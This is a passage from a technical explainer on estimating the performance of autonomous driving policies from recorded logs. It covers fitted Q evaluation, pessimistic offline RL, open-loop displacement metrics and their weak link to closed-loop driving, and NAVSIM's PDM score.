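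The network could also have output −2, which would have made the candidate look far worse than it is. For a fixed policy that nobody tuned to the estimate, extrapolation error can make the estimate too high or too low. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) found in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* that one version of FQE severely overestimated poor policies on the tasks where it did badly. But Kresse cites a 2022 benchmark, NeoRL, in which FQE severely underestimated the true return on every task.

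### Logs without crashes

Driving logs bias FQE's estimates toward optimism because careful human drivers incur hardly any penalties, which leaves the network almost no data from which to learn the penalty for a crash. If the logs contain no penalties, a network that outputs zero for every state and action fits every target exactly, since $0 = 0 + \gamma \times 0$. Like reweighting, FQE can then give a perfect score to any policy, including one that steers into oncoming traffic.

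A few logged crashes would help only a little. If a human driver was hit from behind while waiting at a junction, the network can learn that waiting there sometimes leads to a crash, but it learns little about how dangerous it is to pull out into a 30-metre gap.

Developers can give the network more to learn from by penalising events that occur in ordinary driving, such as getting too close to the vehicle ahead. The estimate then measures how often the policy gets too close, and developers still have to work out how that relates to crashes.

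### Errors that grow with the horizon

In the lorry example, discounting shrank the error at each step back in time. Extrapolation can make the error grow instead. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved how severe this growth can be.

Their setting looks generous. The value of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the state and action, and the logs vary as evenly as possible across all $d$ features. For a single decision, these conditions are enough to get an accurate estimate from a modest amount of data. For $H$ decisions in a row, Wang and colleagues showed that any method whatsoever may need on the order of

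$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^H$$

samples to get within a constant distance of the true value with 90 per cent probability.

The proof constructs a small world in which this happens. At each time step there are $m = d/2$ ordinary states, which appear in the logs, and one extra state, which does not. The extra state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by $\sqrt m$. If the ordinary states are each worth $x$, the extra state is therefore worth $\sqrt m\, x$, and if the estimates for the ordinary states are all off by $\varepsilon$, the estimate for the extra state is off by $\sqrt m\, \varepsilon$. One of the two actions leads from each ordinary state to the extra state of the next time step, so the larger error passes back to the estimates for the ordinary states. It is then multiplied by $\sqrt m$ again in the estimate for the extra state at their time step. After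 $H$ steps the error has grown by a factor of $m^{H/2}$.

With 20 features and ten steps, a policy that starts in the extra state is worth either 0 or 1. The only evidence in the logs of which value is correct is the final reward, which is either +1 or −1. The reward is +1 exactly half the time if the policy is worth 0, and 50.0005 per cent of the time if it is worth 1. Telling these apart requires on the order of ten billion samples. With four features and 80 steps, the formula gives about $10^{24}$ samples.

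This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that traffic has such a structure, but it does show that good features and varied logs do not by themselves guarantee an accurate estimate. Wang and colleagues also give two conditions under which a simple least-squares method related to FQE works. One is that the candidate stays close to the logged behaviour. Their error bound contains a product of one factor per step, each measuring how far the situations one step ahead stray from the data, so the bound can grow very large over a long drive, as importance weights do.

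The other condition is policy completeness, which means the features can represent both the true value function and every intermediate function the method might produce while working backwards. Checking this for driving would require knowing how traffic responds in states that are missing from the logs.

The least-squares estimate in this construction is unbiased, so its enormous errors average out to zero. The theory therefore explains why estimates can be very wrong, but not why they tend to be too high. That bias arises only when someone chooses a policy because of its estimate.

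### Picking whatever scores well

Many candidate policies come from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on logs to choose the actions with the highest predicted value. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes how such a policy favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose two manoeuvres absent from the logs each have a true average value of −0.30, but the network predicts −0.50 for one and −0.10 for the other. The predictions are right on average, but the policy will always choose the second manoeuvre over the first. If braking has a correctly estimated value of −0.15, the policy will even prefer the second manoeuvre to braking, which has half the expected loss.

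A policy that could try the manoeuvre would soon collect the penalties, and further training would correct the estimate. With logs alone, the inflated value stays and goes into the next round of targets. If the developer then quotes the network's own estimate of the finished policy, that number is an average over errors that training selected for being high. Fitting a fresh network with FQE removes some of this, but the fresh network has the same gaps in its data. (Policies trained in a simulator can exploit its flaws in much the same way.)

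Choosing the policy with the highest estimate tends to make that estimate too optimistic, even when no policy has learned from the estimates. Suppose a developer has ten equally good policies, and each estimate has independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of $s$. The highest of the ten estimates will on average be $1.54s$ above the true value. With a hundred policies, it will be $2.51s$ above. This is called the winner's curse, and it happens because a policy can score highest partly through luck. If the true value is −0.10 and $s$ is 0.05, the highest of ten estimates will average about −0.02, which leaves out more than three-quarters of the policy's expected penalty.

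Scoring all ten on the same logs reduces the effect, because shared noise raises or lowers every score together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess falls by half, to $0.77s$. Unequal noise increases the effect, because the policies about which the logs contain the least information are then the most likely to come top. Suppose nine of the ten equally good policies drive much like the human and have noise of 0.02, while the tenth drives quite differently and has noise of 0.2. The tenth will come top more than 40 per cent of the time, and when it does, its score will be about 0.18 too high on average.

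Rescoring the winning policy on logs that weren't used to select it removes the part of its advantage that came from luck in the first set of drives. It can't remove extrapolation error if the new logs come from the same kind of careful driver, because both sets lack the same manoeuvres.

Luck also affects which estimator analysts choose. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare estimators for single decisions by checking each against an unbiased estimate from held-out data. They warn that with many estimators to choose from, a poor one may score best by chance, especially on small datasets. To allow for noise in the comparisons, they adapt the one standard error rule from supervised learning. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) also addresses the choice of estimator.

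### Pessimism and what it guarantees

The main reply to overestimation is to make the estimate deliberately low where data are thin. Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\min_{Q}\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right].$$

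Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the logs, and the last term is the ordinary FQE error. The bracket is a penalty, with strength set by $\alpha$, that lowers the predicted values of actions the candidate would take and raises those of actions the logged driver took. These effects cancel where the two drive alike.

Kumar and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the predicted value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value in every logged state. The proof assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action a nonzero probability in those states. The required $\alpha$ depends on the range of possible rewards and on how often each state appears in the logs, so more data allows a smaller penalty.

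"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compared predicted values with actual returns on three tasks. The predictions from conservative Q-learning (CQL) were below the true value on all three. A common alternative, which trains several networks and takes the lowest of their predictions, tended to overestimate. Networks trained on the same logs can all overestimate the same value, and then even the lowest prediction is too high.

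A guaranteed lower bound is useful for approving a policy. If the bound is good enough for deployment, the policy is too, provided that the assumptions hold. It is much less useful for comparing policies, because the size of the deduction depends on how far the candidate departs from the human. For a single decision with no sampling error, CQL subtracts

$$\alpha \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

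from the true value. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this gap as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

In the 1,000 logged drives, the human pulled out 10 per cent of the time. The sum is 1.78 for a candidate that pulls out half the time and 9 for one that always pulls out. If their true values are −0.10 and −0.05, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, their lower bounds are −0.28 and −0.95. Both bounds are valid, but ranking by them puts the worse policy first, because the deductions differ by 0.72 and the true values by only 0.05.

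If the human driver never pulled out, the best bound the logs support for pulling out is the worst possible score. Every candidate policy that departs from the recorded driving early then gets roughly that score, whether it would drive well or crash immediately.

Lower confidence bounds work on the same principle but subtract a multiple of the estimated uncertainty. In the earlier example, subtracting 1.64 standard deviations lowers the noisy tenth policy's score by 0.33 and the others' by only 0.03, so the noisy policy ranks first about 5 per cent of the time instead of more than 40 per cent. This works only if the analyst knows how noisy each estimate is. With ten candidates, each bound also has to be set at 99.5 per cent confidence instead of 95 for all ten to hold at once with 95 per cent confidence.

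Pessimism doesn't help with hidden confounding either. At the crossing where the human driver relied on eye contact, the logs contain many examples of driving on, so the deduction is small, and more logs would justify an even smaller one.

### Pessimistic training on Waymo's recordings

Pessimism has worked well for training policies. In *From Imitation to Optimization*, Guillen-Perez (2025) compared CQL with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the human's actions. Both methods used about 200,000 recorded driving scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and the strongest cloning network had the same architecture as the CQL policy.

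The reward for CQL combined progress along the route with penalties for discomfort and for a time to collision below 2.5 seconds. Short times to collision can occur in logs without crashes, so the time-to-collision penalty gives the network something more common than a crash to learn from. The policies then drove in 1,000 unseen scenarios in the Waymax simulator.

| | Behavioural cloning | Conservative Q-learning |
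|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.3% | 54.4% |
| Collision | 31.1% | 4.1% |
| Off the road | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The large drop in collisions is good evidence that offline learning with a pessimistic value function can produce better driving than copying. But at least 41 per cent of the CQL runs ended without a success, a collision or a departure from the road, so part of the improvement may come from more hesitant driving. The comparison also did not test whether CQL's value estimates were accurate. Guillen-Perez had to run both policies in a simulator to find out which was better.

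### Benchmarks of the estimates themselves

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of estimators. By Kresse's account, it covered 33 methods in eight simulated environments, from toy problems to an Atari driving game, and no method was consistently best. FQE was often among the best when data were scarce.

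Fu and colleagues followed in 2021 with harder tasks, mostly simulated robots with many joints. For each task they supplied a log and between 10 and 96 policies, and found each policy's true value by running it at least 1,000 times. They scored the estimators in three ways. Absolute error is the difference between the estimated and true values. Rank correlation measures how well the estimates order the policies, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. Regret is the gap in true value between the best policy and the one with the highest estimate. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a ranking may not be enough for deployment, because judging the cost and danger can require an absolute value.

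Coverage made a large difference. In one group of tasks, the logs covered a broad range of possible situations and the policies had learned from those same logs. The average rank correlation was 0.69. In the other group, where it was 0.25, the logs came from mixed sources, including human demonstrations and random exploration, and most of the policies had been trained separately. No method came close to a perfect score on any measure in either group. In the second group, a version of FQE had the lowest absolute error, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimation ranked the policies better.

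These benchmarks took their true values from simulation. Kresse (2024) instead used a real one-tenth-scale race car with a laser scanner on a single indoor track. He wrote two kinds of controller, one that steers towards the widest gap and one that follows a planned racing line, and varied their settings to get 55 policies. Small random changes to every action kept the importance ratios finite. The car made 1,305 runs of up to 12.5 seconds, and 702 of them ended early, usually because the car was about to hit the wall. He used the estimators to predict the values of 15 policies from 480 runs by the other 40.

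The table gives results for two rewards, one for distance covered and one for time survived before a forced stop. Survival scores cannot exceed about 92.

| Method | Distance: rank correlation | Distance: mean error | Survival: rank correlation | Survival: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-run importance sampling | 0.35 | 32.5 | 0.07 | 77.1 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | −0.41 | 31.9 | −0.09 | 74.1 |
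| Kresse's weighted importance sampling | 0.81 | 2.9 | 0.45 | 7.2 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.75 | 3.9 | 0.67 | 7.0 |
| Learned model of the car's motion | 0.81 | 3.4 | 0.71 | 7.2 |
| Hand-built simulator | −0.22 | 9.9 | −0.36 | 22.3 |

The two plain forms of importance sampling failed because their weights shrank almost to zero within a few steps, which pulled every estimate towards zero. Rewards in this experiment were positive, so zero was the worst possible score. Kresse's version rescales the weights at each step and separately estimates the chance that a run reaches that step, to account for runs that ended early.

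FQE did well here, and so did running each policy inside a learned model of the car's motion. Both did better than the hand-built simulator, whose rankings were worse than random. Racing-line controllers that looked less than half a metre ahead weaved on the real car but drove smoothly in the simulator. Some fast gap-seeking controllers crashed much sooner in the simulator than on the track, perhaps because the simulator's friction setting was wrong.

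Estimates from logs can therefore beat a simulator, at least when the logs are as good as these. The 40 logged policies closely resembled the 15 new ones, and 285 of the 480 training runs ended early, so the estimators had plenty of failures to learn from. Kresse cautions that such dense coverage may not be typical, and that he tested only one car on one track. There were also no other road users.

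## Why can a policy match human drivers on recordings and still drive badly?

Many driving papers skip value estimation and report only an open-loop score, which measures the distance between the policy's plan and what the human did. This avoids the problems with importance weights and learned value functions, but the score poorly predicts how the car will behave once the policy is in control.

### Measuring the distance from the human's path

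Displacement error is the straight-line distance between the place where the policy plans to be at some moment and the place where the human was. Papers also call it L2 error, after the mathematical name for straight-line distance. If a plan has $T$ points, with $p_t$ the planned position and $h_t$ the human's, the average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_t - h_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert p_T - h_T \rVert.$$

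Suppose a human brakes to a stop two metres behind a stationary van. Two policies each produce a three-second plan with a point every half second. Plan A brakes slightly harder than the human, so it falls another 0.5 metres behind at each point and ends 3 metres behind. Plan B brakes slightly less and is ahead of the human by the same amounts. Both plans have an ADE of 1.75 metres and an FDE of 3 metres, but plan A stops five metres short of the van and plan B hits it.

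Published scores also depend on how the errors are averaged. Papers that use nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, usually report errors at one, two and three seconds and the mean of the three. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) points out that some teams' code calculates "the error at two seconds" at that moment only, while other teams' code averages the errors at all the points up to it. Plan B would score 2.00 metres by the first method and 1.25 metres by the second.

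Some policies propose several paths, and a common score for them, minADE, counts only the proposal closest to the human's path. Such a policy can score well because of a path the car would not have taken.

### Errors that build on one another

Open-loop evaluation puts the car back on the human's path at every frame. Suppose a policy steers half a degree to the left of the lane's direction on a motorway. At 25 metres per second, its planned path drifts sideways by about 22 centimetres each second. A three-second plan therefore ends 65 centimetres from the human's path, but the next frame was recorded from the middle of the lane, so the next plan starts there. If the policy were driving and did not correct itself, the car would start to cross the lane marking after about four seconds.

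Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how costly this can become. Take a policy that imitates an expert, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of moments at which it chooses a different action, measured in situations that the expert reaches. Each step of a drive costs between 0 and 1. Over $H$ steps, the total cost $C$ of the policy $\pi$ is at most

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + H^2\varepsilon,$$

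where $\pi^*$ is the expert. The horizon is squared because a longer drive gives the policy more chances to make its first mistake and also leaves more time for things to go wrong afterwards.

Suppose the policy's error rate on recordings, $\varepsilon$, is one in a thousand. If the policy never recovers from a mistake, every step from its first mistake onward is bad. A drive of 80 steps (eight seconds) then has about 3.2 bad steps on average, and a one-minute drive of 600 steps has about 149. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the averages would be 0.08 and 0.6, with the same error rate on recordings.

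Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that there are problems where the cost really does grow with the square of the horizon. They also prove a milder bound:

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + u H \varepsilon_\pi.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. When an expert could get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to $H$. But an open-loop test does not measure $\varepsilon_\pi$, which is the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches.

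DAgger, a training method from Ross and colleagues, collects the missing data by letting the policy drive. An expert labels each situation the policy gets into with the right action, and the policy then trains on the combined data. Ross and colleagues tried this in a kart-racing video game, where leaving the track did no harm.

### The copycat problem

A policy can also get a low error without learning to respond to the road. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a car waiting at a red light. The human brakes until the light turns green and then accelerates. A policy that repeats the human's previous action is right at every step except the one where the light changes, which makes it 99.6 per cent accurate on a recording of 250 steps. On the road, it would stay at the light forever, because its own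 previous action is always to brake.

This is called the copycat problem. According to Wen and colleagues, it arises when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the last action from its inputs. Driving meets both conditions, because a car's speed hardly changes in a tenth of a second and two successive camera frames are enough to reveal it. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists "inertia" and "causal confusion" as other names for the problem, and reports that policies commonly learn to recover past actions from image histories even when those actions aren't among the inputs.

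Wen and colleagues looked for the problem in six simulated robot tasks. They trained policies on two successive observations, then measured how well a small network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the imitating policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's. For a walking humanoid, the prediction error was about 38 times smaller for the policy than for the expert. Some of the cheetahs never started to move. The policies with the most predictable actions tended to get the least reward.

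Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal that a policy is just repeating its previous action, because those recordings have the same long runs of repeated actions. Wen and colleagues describe cases where giving a policy past observations made it match held-out demonstrations better but perform its task worse.

The problem still affects how developers train policies. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) describes policies that keep their current speed and brake too late when the car ahead slows. To address this, the group first trains the network to interpret camera images and gives it the car's speed only in a later stage.

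### What researchers found between 2018 and 2023

In a study that is now eight years old, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, a simulator of city driving. They varied the network's depth, its training loss, and the amount of training data (12 minutes to 80 hours). They saved each network at several stages of training and tested each saved version on 25 trips. The main results come from a town and weather that the networks had not trained on.

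Among the half of the versions with the lowest steering error, the correlation between mean squared error and the share of trips completed had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect, so the error accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in success. Absolute error correlated more strongly with success, at 0.61. A cruder score, based only on whether the policy steers in the same direction as the human (left, right or straight on), reached 0.65. Weighting errors by speed, or adding them up over successive steps, gave no further improvement.

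Changing the recordings raised the correlation more, to 0.54 with recordings in which the researchers had disturbed the expert's steering, and to 0.77 with images from two extra cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side. These images resemble what a car would see if it had started to veer off course, so the test covers some of the recovery that ordinary recordings leave out.

Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, and neither set of predictions looked obviously worse. One network completed most of its trips, but the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Its large errors in turns were brief, so they had little effect on its average error.

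Codevilla and colleagues also compared training options, as a developer would. The network with the lowest mean squared error was the best driver in only six of 12 comparisons. These policies controlled only the steering in a simulator, while the expert supplied the throttle and brake. Leaving out the worst half of the versions would normally weaken a correlation, so 0.39 probably understates how well the score separates good networks from hopeless ones, but developers usually have to choose among the good ones.

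Five years later, researchers had moved to nuScenes and much larger networks. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network named AD-MLP, which they called "an impractical toy". It had no camera or lidar input and received only 21 numbers: the car's recent path, velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average L2 error was 0.29 metres, lower than the 0.37 metres of VAD, the best camera-based planner in their comparison.

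The command gave AD-MLP some information that a car on the road would not have, because it was derived, as is common practice, from where the human drove over the next three seconds. Without the command, the error was 0.35 metres. The recent path was also a questionable input, because it came from the human's driving.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the recent path from the network's inputs and scored every method with the same code. They called the reduced network Ego-MLP. The table compares it with two camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD, and with a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed. "Own motion" means data such as the car's speed and acceleration. The last two columns give the percentage of planned paths that overlap another road user and the percentage that cross a kerb.

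| Method | Cameras | Own motion | Average L2 error (m) | Collision (%) | Kerb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Straight ahead | No | Yes | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |

Ego-MLP had the lowest error of the six although it had no view of the road. Even the straight-ahead rule beat both planners when the planners had only camera input. The researchers classed 73.9 per cent of nuScenes as straight driving, where carrying on as before is usually correct. When they replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its plans hardly got worse, but when they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, the plans became absurd.

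The kerb column shows a larger difference between the methods. Ego-MLP crossed kerbs almost twice as often as the better version of UniAD. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) examines how closely offline scores that include such safety checks agree with driving results.

Also in 2023, Dauner and colleagues reported that open-loop and closed-loop rankings conflicted on nuPlan, which has tests of both kinds. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites that work and describes the mismatch as the field's conventional wisdom. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in an earlier stage of the driving system, the models that predict where other road users will go. More accurate predictors did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases a version with up to 86 per cent fewer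 parameters drove as well or better.

### Harder recordings help, up to a point

The nuScenes results reflect a weakness in the dataset as well as in the score. AD-MLP does much worse on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes that each contain one dangerous situation. *ReAL-AD* (2025) gives its open-loop error on that benchmark as 1.98 to 5.29 metres, depending on how far ahead the plan extends. When AD-MLP drove the routes, it completed none of them without an infraction, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). *DriveE2E* tested five policies on its own varied scenes, and AD-MLP had both the largest open-loop error and the worst driving results.

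Displacement error can therefore expose a policy that ignores the road, provided the recordings contain enough moments when carrying on as before is wrong. It does less well at ranking competent policies. Bench2Drive's driving score starts from the percentage of the route completed and multiplies it by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. *MAPLE* (2026) lists four policies that all receive target points, which are coordinates along the intended route:

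| Policy | Average L2 error (m) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| TCP-traj without distillation | 1.96 | 49.3 |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 | 59.9 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 64.2 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 62.4 |

Ranking the policies by error gives nearly the same order as ranking them by driving score. But the ReAL-AD policy, with an error of 0.87 metres, has a driving score of only 40.76 in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its plans are about twice as close to the expert's as TCP-traj's, but it drives considerably worse. The target points may partly explain this, since a policy can steer towards them without understanding much of the scene.

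### Three policies from comma.ai

Goff and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same kind of policy in three ways. One policy was trained only on recordings of human driving, and the other two were trained in simulators built from such recordings. The first simulator shifts and warps recorded images to show the road from a new position, and the second uses a world model, a learned model that generates what the camera would see next. In both simulators, the policy's own steering moved the car, and a separate model supplied the correct action at each step. That model was given the later part of the recording, so it could plot a path from the car's current position back to where the human driver ended up.

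The researchers measured the policies' trajectory error on held-out recordings, then used the policies to steer a car in MetaDrive, a different simulator from the two used in training. In 24 tests, the car started slightly out of position and had to settle into a sensible place in its lane. In 20 others, it had to complete a lane change.

| Training | Trajectory error on recordings | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane-change tests passed |
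|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Warped-image simulator | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| World model | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

A developer who relied on the first column would choose the policy that failed 19 of the 24 lane-centring tests. The gap between that policy and the other two is far too large to be luck. It also fits the theory of compounding error, since human drivers rarely stray from their position in the lane and so provide few examples of returning to it. The other two policies had practised returning to it. This may also explain their slightly higher error on recordings, because they spent some of their training on situations that the recordings do not contain.

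MetaDrive's images look artificial, and the policy trained on recordings had seen only real ones, so unfamiliar graphics may have caused some of its failures. The tests also covered only steering, not braking for other traffic.

comma.ai then released the two simulator-trained policies to users of openpilot, its driver-assistance software. Over about two months, 500 users made 47,047 trips with one and 40,026 with the other, and had the system switched on for 48 and 52 per cent of the distance. These figures show that people found both policies usable under supervision. They are not a measure of safety, and there are none for the policy trained only on recordings.

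### Unfamiliar images and the wrong objective

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar images from the rest of the gap. They built a platform that runs policies in scenes from several datasets and simulators, with traffic that replays a log, follows a rule or behaves aggressively. They studied policies that had learned from recordings and came from research on the non-reactive NAVSIM benchmark.

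Zhao and colleagues call the first cause observational domain shift. The simulator's images differ from those the network trained on, so the network's internal representation of the scene is wrong before it starts planning. To isolate this effect, they kept the car's movements fixed and changed only the images. The plans became much worse, but a learned correction to the representation recovered most of the loss. A real car would supply real images, so this part of the gap comes mostly from the simulator and can make a policy look worse than it would be on the road.

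The second cause, objective mismatch, would remain even on a real road. Training on recordings rewards a policy for matching the human's whole path over the next few seconds, as if the car would follow its plan to the end and the other traffic would move as it did in the recording. In actual driving, the car follows only the start of each plan before it receives new images and plans again, and other drivers respond to it. In the BridgeSim experiments, the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results fell sharply once a simulation ran longer than the policy's plan. Zhao and colleagues conclude that objective mismatch is the main source of the gap between the two.

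Their remedy supports that view. They left the policies' planning networks unchanged but altered how the car chose among the proposed plans. The new rule left out predicted rewards beyond the end of the plan and kept the previous plan unless a new one scored higher. Together with the image correction, this raised the driving scores of three policies in rule-based reactive traffic from 45 to 63, 32 to 54 and 60 to 79. Evidently, the networks had been proposing better plans than the ones the car chose.

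### Waymo's evidence on the other side

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo reported the strongest evidence in favour of open-loop scores. They trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. All the models had the same basic design and training loss, which measures how much probability a model gives to the movements in the recordings. As the researchers increased the computing power used for training, along with model size and data, the loss and displacement error both fell smoothly.

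They then briefly trained the models further to follow a route and had them drive in 30-second simulations. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements, and some was controlled by reactive agents that had learned from human driving. Ten times a second, the policy generated 128 possible paths and chose a new one to follow, favoring paths that were close to the group's average and made more progress. The number of failed simulations fell as training compute rose, along a curve similar to the one for the loss. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

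*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly reports that its policies hit other vehicles and left the road less often as the training set grew, although the improvement levelled off at around 20,000 scenes for policies trained by imitation.

Two features of the Waymo study make agreement between open-loop and closed-loop scores more likely. First, a simulation counted as a failure if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had, so the closed-loop score also partly measures resemblance to the human. Second, the researchers used closed-loop simulations to adjust the progress bonus separately for each model until all the models were about equally assertive. A developer who had only open-loop scores could not make that adjustment.

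Baniodeh and colleagues point out the larger limit themselves. They changed only the scale of their models, whereas earlier studies that found a mismatch had compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives. Suppose, as an invented example, that over a drive of 80 steps, policies made by recipe A depart from the human's action in 2 per cent of steps, and each departure causes one bad step on average. Policies made by recipe B depart in only 1 per cent of steps, but they recover slowly, so each departure causes ten bad steps. A drive then has 1.6 bad steps with A and 8 with B. If more training data halves both error rates, the figures fall to 0.8 and 4. Within each recipe, bad steps fall in proportion to the error on recordings, but B drives worse than A despite its lower error.

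A recipe here includes the training environment, data, loss and inputs as well as the network's design. Goff and colleagues' three policies shared a design but were trained in different environments. Codevilla and colleagues' networks were similar in design but differed in training data and loss, and their prediction error correlated only weakly with how well they drove. In the cases that Wen and colleagues describe, adding past observations alone improved the match with the expert but made the driving worse. All of these changes can alter how a policy recovers from its mistakes, or which cues it relies on, without much effect on its average error.

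Zhao and colleagues are also more sceptical about scale. Citing other scaling studies from 2024 and 2025, they argue that open-loop gains from more data do not carry over reliably to closed-loop driving. Guan and colleagues' 2026 survey likewise concludes that displacement error alone is limited evidence of safe driving. A developer who is only adding data and computing power to a fixed recipe has some reason to treat a falling open-loop error as a sign that the policy is improving. But the error does not show how often the car would crash. After a change to the inputs, the training data or the objective, the developer has to let the policy drive to find out whether lower open-loop error still goes with better driving.

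## Can better offline scores predict real driving?

Displacement error penalises any departure from the human's path, even a harmless one. Since 2024, many researchers have used offline scores based on actual problems, such as a collision or a wheel off the road. These scores agree with closed-loop results much better than displacement error does, but nearly all the evidence comes from comparing one simulation with another.

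### Projecting a plan four seconds ahead

The most widely used of these scores comes from the NAVSIM benchmark. The policy receives sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and plans a path for the next four seconds. A standard controller then drives a simulated car along that path on a simple map of the scene, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The policy gets no new images during those four seconds and cannot change its plan, so the benchmark does not need to generate what the car's cameras would have shown.

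The scorer then checks five things. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give the rules:

| Subscore | Value |
|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object such as a traffic cone, otherwise 1 |
| Drivable area compliance (DAC) | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if the car is ever within 0.9 seconds of hitting something at its current speed and heading, otherwise 1 |
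| Ego progress (EP) | Distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could safely cover |
| Comfort (C) | 0 if the acceleration or its rate of change exceeds set limits, otherwise 1 |

The PDM Score, named after that reference planner (the Predictive Driver Model), combines them:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

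In the lorry example, the candidate holds its speed of 25 metres per second as it pulls out, so it covers 100 metres in four seconds. Suppose the reference planner could also have covered 100 metres. The candidate hits nothing, stays on the road and steers smoothly, so every subscore is 1 and so is the total. The human, who braked at one metre per second squared, covers 92 metres and scores

$$1 \times 1 \times \frac{5(0.92) + 5(1) + 2(1)}{12} = 0.97.$$

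The lane change therefore scores higher than the human's choice. In a longer replay, the faster car would hit the tested car from behind six seconds after the start, but scoring stops at four seconds. Even an earlier rear-end crash would not have counted, because NAVSIM does not blame the tested car when another vehicle hits it from behind. That rule is sensible when the other vehicles can't brake, but it means NAVSIM checks almost nothing behind the car.

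Other faults lower the score a lot. If the candidate had come within 0.9 seconds of hitting the lorry, its score would have dropped to 7/12, or 0.58. If one corner had been over the edge of the road, the score would have been zero.

The published figure is the average of the scores for each scene, usually given as a percentage. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting averaged subscores into the formula instead. Doing so for TransFuser, a camera and lidar policy, gives 80.1 rather than the correct 84.0. A plan that crashes usually also fails on time to collision, so using averaged subscores counts the same loss twice.

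### Harder scenes, and scores above the human's

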